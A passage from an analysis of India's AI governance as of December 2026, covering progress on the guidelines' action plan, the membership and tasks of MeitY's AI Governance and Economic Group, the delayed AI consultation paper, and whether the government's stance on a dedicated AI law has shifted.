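These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on speed. India can regulate quickly when an existing statute gives the government the power it needs. The rules on labelling synthetic content took four months from draft to enforcement. Data protection needed a new statute. Work on it began in 2017, and its main duties take effect in May 2027, almost ten years later.

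One compromise would be to pass a short law early that lets regulators demand information and make rules, and to add detailed duties only when there is evidence for them. But this would give officials broad powers, and groups like SFLC.in already think MeitY uses its powers too freely.

Waiting for evidence also makes sense only if someone is collecting it, and there is still no sign of the national AI incident database.

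### The action plan after thirteen months

The guidelines list eleven short-term tasks without giving dates, so it is hard to call any of them late. This is roughly where they stood in early December 2026:

| Task | Progress |
|---|---|
| Set up the AI Governance Group | Done, with a different name and membership |
| Set up the Technology and Policy Expert Committee | Done |
| Develop a risk classification for India | Nothing published |
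| Find gaps in the law and suggest amendments | Reportedly under way |
| Adopt voluntary frameworks | Some exist, but it is unclear how many companies use them |
| Publish a master circular of applicable laws | Nothing published |
| Prepare for an incident database and complaints system | Proposals and a draft reporting standard, but no database |
| Develop clear liability rules | Not done |
| Expand access to computing power, data and models | Under way |
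| Launch public awareness and training programmes | Training under way; effect on public trust unknown |
| Put safety tools into use | Research funded, but use unclear |

The government has done best at tasks that need money or an office order. According to official figures from late July, reported by Nadkarni, it was supporting 13 projects on responsible AI, had awarded 686 fellowships and had approved 9.3 million hours of GPU time for 237 projects. The 38,000 subsidised GPUs could supply those hours in only about ten days at full use.

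The government has done worst where it would have to decide what duties people and organisations owe one another. The master circular should have been one of the easier tasks, since it would mostly list existing laws and good practice. The closest substitute may be the *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a 21-page guide by the law firm AZB & Partners that groups measures by regulator. A startup could use it to find the relevant rules but could not rely on it as the government's own interpretation.

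MeitY does not appear to have published the compliance schedule the committee suggested either. It is unclear whether the nine to twelve months were for publishing the schedule or complying with it, but they have passed.

### The AI Governance and Economic Group

MeitY created the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) on 13 April 2026. Its founding memorandum, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), names ten members. The group differs from the AIGG that the committee recommended in several ways:

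| | Recommended AIGG | AIGEG |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | IT minister, with the junior IT minister as vice-chair |
| Ministries and departments | IT, home, foreign affairs, science, telecoms | IT, economic affairs, science, telecoms |
| Regulators | RBI, TRAI, SEBI, the competition and data protection authorities, and others | None |
| Other members | NITI Aayog | Principal Scientific Adviser, Chief Economic Adviser, NITI Aayog, National Security Council Secretariat |

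A minister chairs the group, which gives it political weight that would help if it wanted Parliament to pass a law. But he is also responsible for promoting AI, and he runs the railways and broadcasting ministries.

The absence of regulators from the group is a bigger problem, because the guidelines leave most enforcement to them. Nadkarni reported that their absence had raised questions about whether the arrangements were comprehensive. The telecoms secretary could pass on TRAI's views, and the economic affairs secretary could pass on the RBI's, but neither secretary runs the regulator. If TRAI and the RBI define a serious AI incident differently, they cannot settle the difference as members of the group.

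MeitY copied six of the group's nine tasks almost word for word from the guidelines. The other three are a ten-year roadmap for using AI, an assessment of its effects on jobs, and a classification of AI uses as "deploy", "pilot" or "defer". The committee wanted a risk classification, but this one depends on whether data, skills, laws and the labour market are ready. A welfare algorithm could have plenty of data, trained staff and little effect on jobs, and still wrongly cut thousands of families off from benefits. The label "defer" at least lets the group recommend restraint, though the guidelines rank restraint below responsible innovation.

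The Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises the AIGEG. MeitY's secretary chairs the committee and is also a member of the AIGEG. The committee's other members include Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the drafting committee, and representatives of three industry bodies: NASSCOM, the Data Security Council of India and the hardware manufacturers' association MAIT. Tech Observer describes their representation as a formal channel for the industry. Published accounts of the membership do not mention a similar channel for consumers or civil liberties groups.

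Two weeks after the group was created, unnamed officials said it would push for a unified legal framework for AI companies (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). The framework would cover developers of language models and chatbots, and every company offering AI tools in India. One official said these companies "must be held accountable and comply with domestic laws", although they are already required to do so. The plan was an early sign that the government was considering more than amendments to older statutes, but the officials gave few details of what companies would have to do.

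### The delayed consultation paper

In July 2026 Krishnan said that "the time is getting right" to consider a dedicated law, according to Free Press Journal's *Time to think of dedicated law to regulate AI*. On 9 July he added that MeitY would consult interested groups and begin drafting. Later that month the Indian Express reported that the ministry was studying a standalone law, according to a summary by the civil service coaching company Ananta IAS, *India’s Emerging AI Law* (2026). The questions included how much autonomy AI agents should have, whether companies need consent to imitate a person's face or voice, and who is liable for a model. The government had not published a draft bill.

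Vaishnaw's announcement on 8 October therefore followed months of preparation. IANS reported that he wanted the consultation paper to focus on safety, which he called "the most important point". The paper would also cover a human-first approach, skills, inclusion and limits on harm, according to *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026). Several of these themes closely resemble the sutras, so the principles may well survive in any new law.

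The paper was due within 30 days, but by 6 December it was about a month late. MeitY blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, and Hindustan Times noted that it came amid global concerns about AI and encryption.

The ministry's reason is understandable, since a paper that left out the latest models could be out of date by the time it appeared. But new models will keep coming, so the same reason could justify almost any delay. A consultation paper is mainly a way to collect views and does not bind anyone, so MeitY could publish its questions now and add to them later.

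### Has the government changed its mind?

The news site Medianama described Vaishnaw's June call for a law as a reversal of MeitY's position and of his own 2023 reply to Parliament (Azdhan, 2026, *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law*). The government's stated preference has changed. In December 2025 Krishnan wanted to avoid a new law, and by the following July he was preparing to draft one.

However, a new law would not necessarily contradict the guidelines. The committee rejected one only "at this stage" and "given the current assessment of risks", and its action plan includes new laws in the long term. Vaishnaw's October argument that the risks now warrant a law is consistent with that position. His June argument is less consistent with it, because the IT Act was already 25 years old when the committee decided that it was adequate for now.

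He has been more consistent about the limits of legislation. In October 2025 he said that AI "cannot be regulated simply by passing a law" and needed a technical solution, according to NDTV's *India Will Have Deepfake Regulations Very Soon* (2025). He said much the same a year later when he announced the consultation paper.

The government seems to be moving faster than the committee planned. The committee wanted a review of legal gaps and a risk classification first, then amendments, then new laws. Neither the review nor the classification is public, so anyone responding to the consultation may have to comment on a law without knowing which gaps it is meant to fill.

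Whether the government has abandoned the November position will depend mostly on what the law regulates. The committee wanted India to govern the uses of AI and "not to regulate the underlying technology itself". Making hospitals and their suppliers liable for a faulty diagnostic tool would be consistent with that, but requiring a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model would contradict it.
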